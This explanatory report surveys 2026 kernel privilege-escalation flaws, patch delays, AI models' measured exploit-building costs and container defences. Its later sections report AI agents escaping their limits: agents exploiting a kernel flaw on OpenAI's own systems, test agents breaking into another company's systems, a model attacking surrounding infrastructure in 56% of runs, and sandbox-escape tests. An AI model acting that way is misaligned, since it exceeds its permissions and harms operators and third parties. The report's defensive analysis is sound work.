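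Debian still prepared a fix for Dirty Frag within a day. *DSA-6253-1* names the fixed kernel version for Debian 13, and the changelog from Debian (2026) dates that version to the morning of 8 May. Amazon Linux had updates by 13 May, but AWS expected its container images to take until 19 May and EMR until 26 May. Techzine says that attackers had used Dirty Frag as well as Copy Fail, but the University of Wisconsin–Madison's tracker still listed no Dirty Frag attacks in July.

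ZDI-CAN-33367 became public in October 2026, when almost no work had been done to fix it. It is named after the Zero Day Initiative, a programme run by the security company Trend Micro that collects flaws from researchers and reports them to vendors. Mascellino reports that on 20 and 21 October the programme sent this report and five others to both the kernel's maintainers and public mailing lists. There was therefore no private stage, and the working exploit was available to everyone immediately.

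AlmaLinux again moved early, but on 23 October it was still testing its patched kernels. It had released finished patched kernels for Copy Fail within two days of disclosure, helped by a fix the kernel project had published a month before. In October it had no merged fix to copy. Restricting user namespaces would probably have blocked the exploit, but that is more disruptive than blocking an obscure encryption module, because containers that run without root privileges need those namespaces.

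The fix for CVE-2026-23111, by contrast, came before the press coverage, at least on Debian. A single stray character causes this kernel flaw by reversing the logic of a check. *A single character could be enough to let hackers crack your Linux* (Fadilpašić, 2026) covered it in the general technology press on 9 June 2026. Debian had already fixed it in *DSA-6141-1*, along with more than 40 other kernel flaws. Debian numbers its notices in order and had reached number 6239 by 1 May, so this one came out well over five weeks before the article.

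The owner of a Debian machine who installed routine updates and rebooted would have been safe before most people had heard of the flaw. An owner who waited for news of a serious problem would have been exposed until then to anyone who had read the fix. Routine updates could in principle have protected owners against Copy Fail too, but the distributions had not yet turned the public fix into updates they could install.

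When flaws are disclosed close together, the periods when they stay open overlap. Dirty Frag became public eight days after Copy Fail, and blocking the Copy Fail module did not protect against it. Techzine reports that a related flaw, Fragnesia, then appeared just as organisations had finished dealing with the previous ones. On AWS's schedule, EMR would be open to Copy Fail for 21 days and to Dirty Frag for 19. With the overlap, a local process there would have had at least one public root exploit to try for 27 days, from 29 April to 26 May.

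## How much have AI agents lowered the cost of breaking a user boundary?

A process that relies on public exploits has to wait for someone to publish one. An AI agent that can build an exploit from a fix only has to wait for the fix, and one that can find unknown flaws doesn't have to wait. Skilled people could do both long before 2026, but they were few and their time was expensive. In AI companies' own tests, a working root or SYSTEM exploit now costs between $1,000 and $2,000 in model fees.

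### From a Windows update to SYSTEM

*Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest Windows test. The Anthropic researchers chose 21 Windows kernel flaws from January and February 2026 that let a local user gain privileges. The flaws were newer than the training data of every model tested, so no model could have learned an exploit from it.

Each model got what an attacker would have on the day of the update: the old and new versions of the flawed program, a comparison of the two and Microsoft's short description of the flaw, but no source code. It had three attempts at each flaw, working on a Windows Server 2025 machine from an account with few privileges and no network access.

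The first goal was to crash the machine, which proves that an attacker has found the flaw and can trigger it on demand. The second was to gain SYSTEM privileges. The researchers reran each submitted program on a fresh machine to confirm the result, and used another AI model to check for cheating.

| Model | Flaws that it used to crash Windows | Flaws that it used to reach SYSTEM |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 18 of 21 | 8 of 21 |
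| Claude Opus 4.8 | 15 of 21 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 13 of 21 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 of 21 | 0 |

Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had offered only to selected partners, produced its first crash in 31 minutes and all 18 within six hours, for about $2,200. The eight SYSTEM exploits cost $15,700, or about $2,000 each. The slowest exploit took about 5.7 hours, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours*.

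A crash cost about $120, and a full takeover cost about 16 times as much. The weaker models failed at the full takeover. In several attempts, Opus 4.8 built most of the parts of an attack but could not combine them.

Microsoft's advisories rated exploitation of 14 of the 21 flaws "less likely" or "unlikely". Mythos Preview crashed Windows with 13 of those 14 and reached SYSTEM through at least one rated "unlikely". A crash alone doesn't prove such a rating wrong. But Xiao and colleagues point out that the ratings assume a human attacker, and an owner who delayed updates because of them would be taking a bigger risk than they suggest.

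The researchers picked this kind of flaw partly because a program can easily check whether an attack has worked, so the rate of eight out of 21 can't be applied to the hundreds of elevation flaws that Microsoft now fixes every month.

### One hundred Linux flaws and forty attempts

Two months earlier, Anthropic had tried something similar on Linux. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, gave the model a list of 100 memory flaws reported in the Linux kernel in 2024 and 2025 and asked it to select the ones that looked exploitable. It selected 40. They then asked it to write a root exploit for each, combining the flaw with others if necessary. More than half of the attempts succeeded without human help. One of the exploits took less than a day and cost less than $2,000, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new AI model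 finds and exploits zero-days across every major OS*.

At least 21 of the original 100 flaws therefore led to root. The number could be higher, because nobody tried to exploit the 60 flaws that the model rejected, and some of the failed attempts might have succeeded with more time.

The list contained only memory flaws, and Carlini and colleagues do not explain how they chose them, so the result does not show that a fifth of all kernel CVEs give root. They also did not check whether an ordinary machine would be running the flawed code. Alsawaf's triage left only three useful local flaws out of 481, but it started from every kernel CVE in a three-week period, so both results can be right.

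The April result has two other minor weaknesses. The two exploits that the team described in detail need a permission that ordinary users lack on most hardened machines. The flaws had also been public for more than a year, so the model might have learned about them in training. Carlini and colleagues doubt that this explains much, since the model wrote equally complex exploits for unpublished flaws. The June Windows test used newer flaws, so it is better evidence on this point.

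The same work shows how much a local account helps an attacker. Mythos Preview found many Linux kernel flaws that an attacker could trigger over the network, but it could not exploit any of them, even after several thousand scans. It did get root from an ordinary account, in nearly a dozen cases by combining two, three or four flaws. The advantage of a local account may already be shrinking, because by October Anthropic had used the remote MPTCP flaw to run commands as root.

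### Why do success rates differ so much?

Academic tests, mostly of older models, measure the stages of an attack separately. *Patch-to-PoC* (Pu, Li and colleagues, University of California, Riverside, 2026) tested an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex Max on 100 flaws that people had already exploited in Google's kernelCTF contest. The agent received only the fix for each flaw and crashed the unpatched kernel in 56 cases. An attempt cost about $4 and took 19 minutes on average, counting failures.

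At that price, an attacker could try all 2,000 or so CVEs fixed in Linux 7.2 for about $8,000. The success rate would be lower because most of those flaws are not known to be exploitable.

The next stage is to turn a flaw into a building block for an attack, such as the ability to change a chosen part of the kernel's memory. *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 45 such tasks. The best performer used Claude Opus 4.6, which predates Mythos Preview. Given a description of the flaw and its fix, it solved 14 of 25 Linux tasks and one of 20 Windows tasks. When also given a program that triggered the flaw, it solved 23 Linux tasks and eight Windows tasks. The researchers warn that the tasks and tools for the two systems differed, so the gap does not show that Windows is harder to attack.

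The repeated runs are more relevant to a determined local process. When given a triggering program, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 solved about ten of the 25 Linux tasks in an average run, but over five runs it solved 21 of them at least once. A single-attempt test can therefore greatly underestimate how likely a process is to succeed if it keeps trying.

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents could carry out a complete attack. For each of 193 Linux kernel flaws, an agent received an input that triggered the flaw and had two hours to take control of the kernel. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded with 22 flaws and Mythos Preview with 12, while no other model succeeded with more than one. The researchers had switched off some standard defences for those runs. When they repeated the successful tasks with the defences on, GPT-5.5 succeeded with eight and Mythos Preview with three.

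Mythos Preview's success rate fell from more than half of its attempts in April to 6% in May, or under 2% with defences. The model was the same, but the May test was much stricter. Its list included flaws that an automated tester had reported and that may not be exploitable, whereas in April the model had chosen its own targets. Wang and colleagues also rejected any attack that used a different flaw from the assigned one, though a real attacker could use either. The two-hour limit was also too short, because in a longer run across the whole benchmark, which also covers browsers and other programs, Mythos Preview was still adding successes after six hours.

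### Who finds the unknown flaws?

In all these tests, somebody had already found the flaw. An agent that finds a new flaw is a bigger threat, because the owner has no fix to install.

AI helped researchers find Copy Fail and GhostLock, which people had overlooked for nine and 15 years respectively. Such a search can take little experience. Mascellino reports that Lee Jia Jie found CVE-2026-53264, the July zero-day in the kernel's network scheduler, during an internship at the security company STAR Labs, in his first work on the Linux kernel. He used AI to identify the bug, produce a crash and make the flaw easier to trigger.

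Lee prepared an exploit for TyphoonPwn 2026, a hacking contest that offered up to $70,000 for a Linux root exploit. Eleven entrants drew lots for the order, and he drew the eighth slot. The category closed after three entrants had won, so he never demonstrated his attack there. The other entrants who didn't win may also have had exploits that nobody saw.

An AI system called KyleBot had reported the same flaw two days before the contest. The flaw had been in the kernel for two to three years before two searchers found it independently. Lee concluded that AI can make searching for unknown flaws resemble working on known ones. For an owner, this means a flaw that one researcher is keeping secret may not stay secret for long.

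AI searches also miss flaws, so code may still be unsafe after a model has searched it and found nothing. Mythos Preview identified a related flaw in the part of the kernel that contained Bad Epoll, but it missed Bad Epoll itself. Jaeyoung Chung then found it by hand, according to SC Media's *‘Bad Epoll’ vulnerability allows root access on Linux and Android* (2026). Bad Epoll is hard to notice because it depends on very precise timing. Lee also reported blind spots and faulty reasoning in the AI tools he used.

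### What newer models can do

OpenAI tested its GPT-6 Astra model on an operating system kernel configured to resist attack. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026), the model found several previously unknown flaws and built a working local privilege escalation exploit within 12 hours. It had the source code, web access and up to 64 helper agents. Human experts supervised for safety but were not allowed to suggest ideas. OpenAI doesn't name the operating system or give the cost.

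Irregular, an outside laboratory, also tested Astra, using 226 challenges that involved real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's own result unless the two organizations used "hardened" differently, and neither has published enough detail to check.

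Scores on ExploitGym have risen too. Mythos Preview had the best result in May, with 157 of all 898 tasks, or 17%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives these figures for later models:

| Model | ExploitGym tasks solved |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 30.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 22.0% |

Only about a fifth of the tasks involve the Linux kernel, and OpenAI replaced the two-hour limit with a limit on how much text a model could produce. The table therefore shows that models have generally improved at writing exploits, but not how often their attacks gain root. Memory of old flaws does not fully explain the improvement. On a separate set of browser flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended, Astra scored 39.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol 5.5%.

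The largest result came on 4 November. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* describes a single run, costing $1.2 million in model fees, in which an automated system confirmed 948 local privilege escalation flaws in Linux and wrote a patch for each. Kovacs (2026) reports in *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws* that the agents built a working root exploit for every flaw.

OpenNET's *948 уязвимостей в ядре Linux с подтверждёнными эксплоитами для получения прав root* (2026) reports that the agents first picked out the most promising 7% of the kernel's code, about 2.8 million lines. They found 1,724 flaws there, including 948 with confirmed exploits for gaining root and another 291 that they could use to leak information. They tested the exploits on typical Linux distributions with standard defences switched on.

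The public record from late April to early December 2026 contains 36 to 40 local flaws with a demonstrated exploit, and one OpenAI run produced about 25 times as many. Published exploits were evidently a small sample of the existing ways to become root.

Far fewer of the 948 would work on a machine that exposes less of its kernel. Only 21 gave root in the restricted setup that Google uses for kernelCTF. That is still a lot, because contestants had demonstrated 26 there in all of 2026.

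### What does one exploit cost?

| Task | Result | Model fees | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash Linux, starting from a fix (Pu and colleagues) | 56 of 100 flaws | About $4 per flaw tried | 19 minutes on average |
| Crash Windows, starting from an update (Xiao and colleagues) | 18 of 21 flaws | About $120 per crash | 31 minutes for the first, under six hours for all |
| Reach SYSTEM on Windows, starting from an update (Xiao and colleagues) | 8 of 21 flaws | About $2,000 per exploit | Up to 5.7 hours |
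| Become root on Linux through a known flaw (Carlini and colleagues) | One example | Under $2,000 | Under a day |
| Find a Linux flaw and become root (OpenAI) | 948 flaws | About $1,280 per exploit | Unclear |

The last row is surprising because OpenAI paid less to find and exploit a Linux flaw than Anthropic had paid five months earlier to exploit a known Windows flaw. OpenAI had newer models and readable source code, and it spread its costs over a very large batch.

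OpenNET compares OpenAI's figure with the $20,000 to $70,000 that hacking contests pay for a similar exploit, and finds that the prizes are 16 to 55 times higher. That probably overstates the fall in cost. A prize has to cover a person's failed attempts and years of training. The contest also chooses the target, while OpenAI could count whichever flaws turned out to be easy.

The run's total cost, divided among the 21 exploits that worked in Google's restricted setup, was about $58,000 each. That is within the range of contest prizes and not far below the $92,337 that Google paid for Bad Epoll and for GhostLock. A search aimed at that setup would presumably be cheaper. On present evidence, AI has cut the cost of getting root on an ordinary Linux machine by perhaps a factor of ten or more, but the saving on a locked-down machine is unknown.

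The change in speed is easier to see. Xiao and colleagues cite a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant, in which 16 of 25 known flaws took a month or more to exploit.

Besides paying model fees, researchers had to build the test systems, and they gave the agents machines that could crash and restart as often as necessary. A process that kept crashing its own host would soon draw attention. To avoid that, it would need to test its attack on a copy of the system elsewhere, which takes computing power and knowledge of the exact software versions.

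Access to a capable model is another obstacle. The companies ran these tests with their usual safeguards off. When Wang and colleagues turned OpenAI's filters back on for GPT-5.5, the filters stopped 88% of attempts before the model's first action, and none of the rest made progress towards an exploit. Models with downloadable weights have no such filter, but those in the academic tests were much weaker. Kimi K2.5 solved only two of the 25 Linux tasks set by Jang and colleagues, even when given a program that triggered the bug. Axios reported in June that some open models were already finding bugs about as well as Mythos Preview, though finding a bug is cheaper than exploiting it.

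### Do defenders gain as much as attackers?

Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to benefit more in the end, but say the period before then "may be tumultuous". Defenders now use fuzzers to find bugs on a large scale, although people once feared that these tools would mostly help attackers. Developers could use AI models in the same way and fix flaws before releasing code. OpenAI's run supports the expectation that defenders will benefit, because the agents that attacked the kernel also wrote the patches.

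But a patch protects nobody until it is running. In April, maintainers had fully fixed fewer than 1% of the potential flaws that Mythos Preview had found. Pu and colleagues report that distributions often take dozens of days, and occasionally more than half a year, to adopt a fix after it enters the Linux source code. Every published fix also shows attackers where the flaw was, so as long as owners take weeks to install updates, finding and fixing more flaws also gives attackers more flaws to exploit on unpatched machines.

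Windows Autopatch, a Microsoft service that manages updates for companies, typically takes seven days to offer an update to 90% of a company's devices, and it forces a restart on day 11. An attacker who needed a month to build an exploit would have been too late for every device that kept to this schedule, but one who needs six hours has more than ten days to use the exploit on the last devices to restart.

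Attackers may also run out of flaws, since overlapping discoveries suggest that the supply is limited. *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that a third of the flaws in OpenAI's run were already under public discussion. KyleBot and Lee also found the same flaw a short time apart.

The supply of flaws doesn't seem close to exhausted, however. If other people had found that third independently, and OpenAI's flaws were a fair sample of all those that give root, two thirds of such flaws would have been publicly unknown before the run. The true share is probably higher, because different searchers tend to find the same easy flaws first. Flaws also last much longer on people's machines than in the newest source code. A server that still runs last spring's kernel has every flaw that developers have removed since.

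The fall in exploited zero-days that Childs saw in Microsoft's November release is weaker evidence for the defenders. As he argued, attackers can work from patches instead, and Mythos Preview did so successfully in the Windows test by Xiao and colleagues. This method works only until owners install the updates. AI is relatively weak at finding new flaws in closed-source software, but that may not last. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview had already found ways to escalate privileges on closed-source desktop systems.

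All three arguments are much stronger when the owner installs fixes and restarts within hours. Xiao and colleagues would rather reduce the number of flaws by rewriting critical components in programming languages that prevent memory errors and adding defences that block whole classes of attack. This work takes years, so for now the delay in patching matters more.

### Have agents done this outside a test?

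An operating system user boundary failed in at least one publicly reported incident. *OpenAI Agents Exploited Linux Kernel Flaw on Company’s Own Systems* (Kovacs, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI's agents had used a Linux kernel flaw, CVE-2026-53362, to gain privileges on the company's systems. CISA added that flaw to its catalogue together with a flaw in JFrog's software, which OpenAI's agents had also exploited, but the JFrog case was a failure of an application rather than a user boundary. In the July incident at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, agents taking the ExploitGym test broke into another company's systems because the test's isolation and that company's defences failed.

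These cases show that agents can cross such boundaries in practice, but there are too few to estimate a rate, and all involve one company's agents.

An AI agent that can break a user boundary may or may not try to. OpenAI built a test modelled on the Hugging Face incident, in which an agent with a very hard task could attack the systems around it instead of solving the task. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked those systems in 56% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in none, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), even though Astra is better at writing exploits. OpenAI cautions in the system card that a model that shows no failures in its tests may still behave unreliably elsewhere.

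## What do containers and system-call restrictions add?

A container starts as an ordinary process, which the container software restricts further. The process keeps its user ID, which the host's kernel still checks, so an attacker inside the container faces both the user boundary and the added restrictions. Those restrictions make the host safer only if they keep the attacker from reaching the code that contains the flaw.

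### Building a container around a process

Docker, a widely used program for running containers, gives a new process its own namespaces, each a private view of one kind of resource, such as the list of running programs, the network connections or the file tree. Docker fills the file tree from an image, a packaged set of files. The process can't open another user's files or stop another user's programs, because they don't appear in its view. Most of the host's privileged programs are hidden too, including snap-confine and PackageKit, which both had flaws in 2026 that could give a local user root access.

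Docker also puts the process in a control group, which can limit its memory and processor use. These limits do little to prevent privilege escalation, but they can stop a program from freezing the machine by using up all the memory.

Docker also reduces the process's privileges. Linux divides root's power into about 40 permissions, called capabilities, such as the ability to change network settings or load kernel modules. A program in a Docker container runs as root unless someone has chosen another account, but Docker removes most of root's capabilities. An ordinary account normally has none, so a program in a container can start with slightly more privilege than one running under an ordinary account.

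A system-call filter, known on Linux as seccomp, limits which requests the process can make to the kernel. Docker's default filter blocks about 44 of more than 300 system calls, according to its documentation. Some of the blocked calls affect things that have no namespace, such as the clock, so a change made in one container would affect every other. Others include one that caused an old container breakout and one that is poorly tested.

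The filter permits only the system calls on its list. Datadog, a monitoring company, points out that this also protects against dangerous calls that kernel developers add later, because new calls stay blocked until somebody allows them. It cites CVE-2022-0185 as an example, a kernel flaw whose exploit needed a call that Docker's filter already blocked.

Finally, the host may apply mandatory access control through AppArmor or SELinux. Under ordinary Linux permissions, the owner of a file decides who may read it. Mandatory access control adds rules that the owner cannot override, so an administrator can block every container from using certain files or kernel features, even if the program inside runs as root.

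The kernel enforces all of these restrictions, so a program that takes control of the kernel can remove them from itself.

### One kernel for every container

Copy Fail shows how a kernel flaw can get past containers and system-call restrictions. Docker's default settings let containers use the kernel's encryption interface, where the flaw was, and an attacker needed no privileges beyond those of a default container (Docker, 2026). A host was exposed unless it had a patched kernel or Docker version 29.4.3.

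The damage could also spread before the attacker controlled the host. When several containers read the same file, the kernel keeps one copy in memory for all of them, even though namespaces give each container its own view of the files. Copy Fail let a program alter that copy, and other containers and the host then read the altered file.

University of Toronto's *“Copy Fail” Linux kernel LPE and container escape* (2026) lists shared Linux machines and container hosts among the first systems to patch, and notes 91 versions of the exploit by the day after disclosure. InfoQ (2026) reports a similar warning from Bugcrowd, a company that runs bug bounty programmes. Bugcrowd considered three kinds of system particularly exposed: container clusters with several customers on one kernel, build machines that run code submitted by strangers, and containers in which AI agents run commands. In all three,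 the owner lets untrusted programs run, so the attacker needs only the local flaw.

Whittaker reports that the people who found GhostLock could use it to escape from containers. The flaw is in code that programs use to coordinate their threads. So many programs need this code that a system-call filter could hardly block it without breaking ordinary software. The same is true of the code that contains Bad Epoll.

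### Which flaws got through the filter?

The best evidence on system-call filters comes from Google Cloud's *GKE* (2026), a feed of security bulletins for Google Kubernetes Engine. Kubernetes runs containers across many machines, and Google offers it in two main forms, Autopilot and Standard. Google applies a default system-call filter to every container in Autopilot, but owners normally have to request it in Standard. The bulletins list which form each flaw affects, so they show what the filter changes.

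The table covers hosts that run Container-Optimized OS, Google's slimmed-down Linux. GKE Sandbox is an optional layer based on gVisor, a program that handles most system calls in place of the host's kernel.

| Google's kernel bulletins | Total | Affect containers without the filter | Affect containers with the filter | Affect GKE Sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-October to early December 2025 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
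| January to mid-May 2026 | 17 | 16 | 4 | 0 |

The filter stopped 12 of the 16 flaws in the 2026 bulletins that could otherwise have affected a container on these hosts, but only two of six in late 2025. Over both periods it stopped 14 of 22, or nearly two thirds. The sample is small, and the figures come from Google's assessments rather than published attacks. But they compare the same flaws on the same system with and without the filter, which makes them more useful than a list of famous exploits.

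Four of the 2026 flaws in the bulletins worked from inside a container with ordinary settings: Copy Fail and three that received little publicity, CVE-2025-40214, CVE-2025-39964 and CVE-2025-38616. GhostLock, which is not in the bulletins, also worked. Including GhostLock, 18 flaws have a reported result for 2026, and a filter or missing code blocked the other 13.

| Flaw | Can a program in a filtered container use it? | Reason |
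|---|---|---|
| Copy Fail | Yes | Default filters allowed the encryption interface |
| GhostLock | Yes, according to its finders | Ordinary programs need the affected feature |
| Dirty Frag, in IPsec | No | The filter blocks new user namespaces |
| Dirty Frag, in RxRPC | Not on Google's own Linux | The module is missing there, but Ubuntu has it |
| Fragnesia | Not on Google's own Linux | Probably missing code |
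| CVE-2026-23111 | No | The filter blocks it by default |

Dirty Frag consists of two flaws. Google found that its Autopilot containers were safe, while Sysdig, a company that sells container security software, wrote that an attacker could get from "most Kubernetes pods" to root on the host (a pod is a group of containers that Kubernetes runs together). Both can be right, because Sysdig was describing containers without tight restrictions, and many Kubernetes owners never turn the filter on. Google's finding also depended on its own version of Linux, which lacks the module for the second flaw.

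Broadcom reported the same pattern for VMware's Kubernetes service. Hosts running Ubuntu were vulnerable to Dirty Frag and Fragnesia in some circumstances, while hosts running Photon, VMware's own small Linux distribution, were not. A host that only runs containers doesn't need code for unusual networking protocols, and its containers are safer without it.

For most of the local flaws published since April 2026, no one has reported whether they work from inside a container. Docker's system-call filter would probably stop DirtyAH6, TUNderflow and PPPoEject, because they need user namespaces. Exposure to the flaws in RDS and SCTP depends mainly on whether the host supplies those modules. Of the five flaws with the widest reach, Copy Fail and GhostLock worked from containers, and Bad Epoll probably would. A good filter on a minimal host stopped Dirty Frag and would probably stop ZDI-CAN-33367.

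The filter is especially valuable when a patch is late. Google listed the fixed versions for Dirty Frag on 24 June, 48 days after the flaw became public. It listed those for Fragnesia on Ubuntu hosts on 16 July, nine weeks after the Fragnesia bulletin. Some of these versions may have been available before Google listed them. Until a host had a fixed version, only its settings and the modules it lacked protected it from a container with a public exploit.

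### Docker's two attempts to block Copy Fail

Docker's engineers first changed the default filter in version 29.4.2 to block the encryption interface, but an older way of making the same request could bypass that rule. The filter could not distinguish harmless uses of the older method from dangerous ones, so the engineers then blocked the method altogether, assuming that few modern programs still used it.

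The change cut off networking for many 32-bit programs, including older games and some programs written in Go. Owners could restore the old behaviour with their own filter, but that made Copy Fail reachable again.

Docker 29.4.3 moved most of the blocking to AppArmor and SELinux. A system-call filter inspects a request as it enters the kernel, whereas AppArmor and SELinux check it when the kernel is about to create the connection, regardless of how the program made the request. They could therefore block the encryption interface without blocking other connections. Docker kept its first filter rule as an additional layer.

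This protection depends on the host. The older route stayed open on machines with neither AppArmor nor SELinux, and SELinux users were protected only if Docker's support for it was switched on. Docker's default restrictions can therefore differ between machines running the same version of Docker.

For many owners, Docker's update was quicker than a new kernel because it required restarting only Docker, not the host. Ubuntu was already blocking the flawed module by 30 April, and owners of many other systems could block it by hand, so Docker overstates its role when it claims that for several days its software was the only place where users could do anything without waiting for a kernel rebuild. But its update also reached people who would never have read instructions for blocking a kernel module.

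### Flaws in the container software

Containers also add code that can fail. When somebody starts a container, a program with root access on the host sets up the container's namespaces, files and permissions. On many systems that program is runc, which Docker and Kubernetes both use. A bug in how runc prepares a container can let an attacker reach the host even if the kernel has no flaw.

In November 2025, Google published a bulletin on three flaws in runc, CVE-2025-31133, CVE-2025-52565 and CVE-2025-52881. Each let an attacker who could supply a malicious image escape the container and gain root on the host. The flaws affected containers in both GKE Standard and GKE Autopilot, so Google's system-call filter did not prevent the escapes, but GKE Sandbox was unaffected. Google added the fixed versions to its bulletin 17 days later.

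*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) describes an earlier runc flaw, CVE-2024-21626, through which a specially prepared container could reach the host's files. AI agents' containers often depend on runc, though the flaw was not specific to agents.

In July 2025, the security company Wiz disclosed a similar flaw, CVE-2025-23266, in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, which gives containers access to graphics processors. Wiz showed that a malicious container image could take control of the host. The flaw especially matters for AI services, which often run many customers' containers on machines with NVIDIA processors.

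In June 2026, Google reported five flaws in containerd, the program that manages containers on its hosts. The worst could let somebody with permission to create containers take over the machine. GKE Sandbox did not help, because it isolates only running containers, and containerd acted on the attacker's settings on the host before the sandbox started.

Most of these flaws are of little use to a program already confined in an ordinary container, because the attacker has to supply an image or create a new container, and the program can do neither. But build services run images from their users, and some AI agents can start containers as part of their work. Owners of such systems have to count flaws in runc and containerd as well as in the kernel.

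### Settings that remove the protection

Docker and Kubernetes also let the owner weaken this protection by switching off the system-call filter, restoring capabilities or sharing parts of the host's file system with a container. These settings all have legitimate uses, and they often get a program working when the restrictions block it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* warns that such weaknesses arise easily in developers' tools, hastily built tests and early versions of AI agents.

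According to Google's bulletins, 12 of the 17 kernel flaws from 2026 did not affect Autopilot containers by default, but could affect a container whose owner had switched off the filter or granted it the capability to administer the network. One such change could raise the number of flaws a container was exposed to from four to 16.

*Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of models in deliberately weakened containers. A late-2025 model escaped in 56% of attempts, and an April 2026 model escaped at least once on every task.

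Survey data on agents suggest that unsafe settings are common. One study in Rashidi's survey collected from GitHub 1,709 lists of commands that an AI agent may not run. Between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists could be bypassed, depending on the kind of workaround the researchers tried. These lists are not part of a container, but people sometimes rely on them for the same purpose. Unlike Docker's filter, which rejects any system call not explicitly allowed, such a list requires its writer to think of every dangerous command in advance.

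Another study reviewed 290 public reports of misuse across 13 systems for building agents. Users often had to choose between giving an agent unrestricted access to their files and constantly approving its actions. People may turn off a restriction that keeps interrupting their work, even if it performs well in tests.

Google recommends three container settings that cause few problems for most programs: running the program under an account other than root, keeping the default system-call filter on, and enabling an option that stops the program from gaining privileges through set-user-ID programs. Google calls these partial mitigations, and none of them would have made a vulnerable kernel safe from Copy Fail.

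### Did blocking io_uring work?

Removing a risky kernel feature is a stronger measure than filtering individual uses of it. The best-documented case is io_uring, a component that speeds up reading and writing. 60% of one year's entries to Google's prize programme exploited it, as did every entry that beat Google's experimental defences. By June 2023, Google had paid about $1 million for io_uring exploits, more than half of all the prize money to that date. Google concluded that only trusted components could safely use io_uring.

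Docker's default filter also blocks io_uring because, according to the documentation, it has security flaws that attackers can use to break out of containers. A user's request on GitHub to allow it, *io_uring is blocked by the default seccomp profile*, concerns a version of Docker built in March 2024, so the block is at least that old. The user noted that the filter still allowed an older set of functions for similar work. A program that can use those loses some speed but keeps working.

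Blocking io_uring would not necessarily prevent 60% of attacks, because researchers competing for a prize pick the part of the kernel where they expect to find a flaw most quickly, and io_uring was new and changing fast. After Google disabled it on the main contest target, researchers kept finding exploitable flaws elsewhere. A block stops every exploit that needs the blocked feature, including unpublished ones, but a patient attacker can look for a flaw in the features that remain available.

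OpenAI's November run supports both points. Its agents built exploits for typical Linux systems, and the restricted setup from Google's contest stopped about 98% of them. But 21 still worked, and any one of those would be enough for an attacker.

### The dispute over user namespaces

User namespaces let an ordinary user act as root inside a private environment. They can make a machine both safer and easier to attack, and people who agree about io_uring often disagree about them.

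Rootless containers need user namespaces. Docker's main program usually runs as root, and root inside a container is the same account as root outside it, so only the container's other restrictions separate them. In a rootless container, both the container software and "root" inside the container run as ordinary accounts on the host. If a bug in runc lets a program escape, the program has no special rights on the host and still has to get past the user boundary. Web browsers also use user namespaces to isolate web pages.

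A program acting as root in its own namespace can use parts of the kernel that are otherwise closed to ordinary users. For instance, it can configure its own private network, and so run networking code that developers once expected only administrators to reach. If that code has a flaw, the program can use it to attack the kernel.

Google's 2023 post doesn't give the share of prize entries that needed user namespaces, but its later bulletins allow a rough estimate. Google explains that to exploit the IPsec flaw in Dirty Frag, a program needs the capability to administer the network, which it can get by creating a user namespace. The other 11 flaws that become usable when an owner grants that capability or removes the filter look similar. If they work the same way, 12 of the 17 flaws from January to May 2026, or about 70%, needed a user namespace or an unusually permissive setting. Including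 the late-2025 bulletins, the share is 14 of 23, or about 60%. Google also paid a bonus for exploits that didn't use user namespaces, which suggests that exploits often relied on them.

Many distributions still let any user create these namespaces. Ubuntu now restricts them through AppArmor, according to the security company Mondoo's account of Dirty Frag. That restriction could block the IPsec flaw but not the one in RxRPC. Hardly anybody uses the RxRPC module, but Ubuntu was one of the few distributions that supplied it by default.

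The restriction may also be incomplete. TuxCare got root on Ubuntu 26.04 with ZDI-CAN-33367, an exploit that probably needs user namespaces. Either the exploit got past the restriction, or it doesn't need user namespaces, or the test machine had different settings. Ubuntu also has to make exceptions for browsers and other programs that depend on user namespaces, and an attacker can look for these exceptions.

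Much of the disagreement goes away once we know where the untrusted program runs. If it runs under a plain user account, letting every user create user namespaces exposes a lot of kernel code for little benefit, and the owner should restrict them where possible. If it runs only inside containers, the owner can let the container software create a user namespace and use a filter, such as Docker's default one, to stop the program inside from creating more. With this setup, a flaw in runc does less damage and the program gains little extra access to the kernel.

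The choice is hardest on a machine where untrusted users run their own containers, such as a university server shared by students. The students need user namespaces to run containers without root, but any of them could use the same permission to attack the kernel. No setting fully provides both rootless containers and protection from such attacks, so the server's owner has to patch quickly or give each student a virtual machine.

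### Should anyone rely on a container alone?

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, as summarised by Marchand and colleagues, warns that standard containers are generally not a strong enough security boundary by themselves. It recommends isolation by a hypervisor as the minimum, with a container inside the virtual machine to remove network access and other privileges the program does not need.

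Google Cloud also advises customers not to rely on containers as a boundary, because "container breakout vulnerabilities are very common". Google sells the sandbox it recommends instead, so it has a commercial interest in the advice, but its own bulletins support the claim. They list eight kernel flaws in about seven months that could affect even its filtered containers, not counting flaws in runc.

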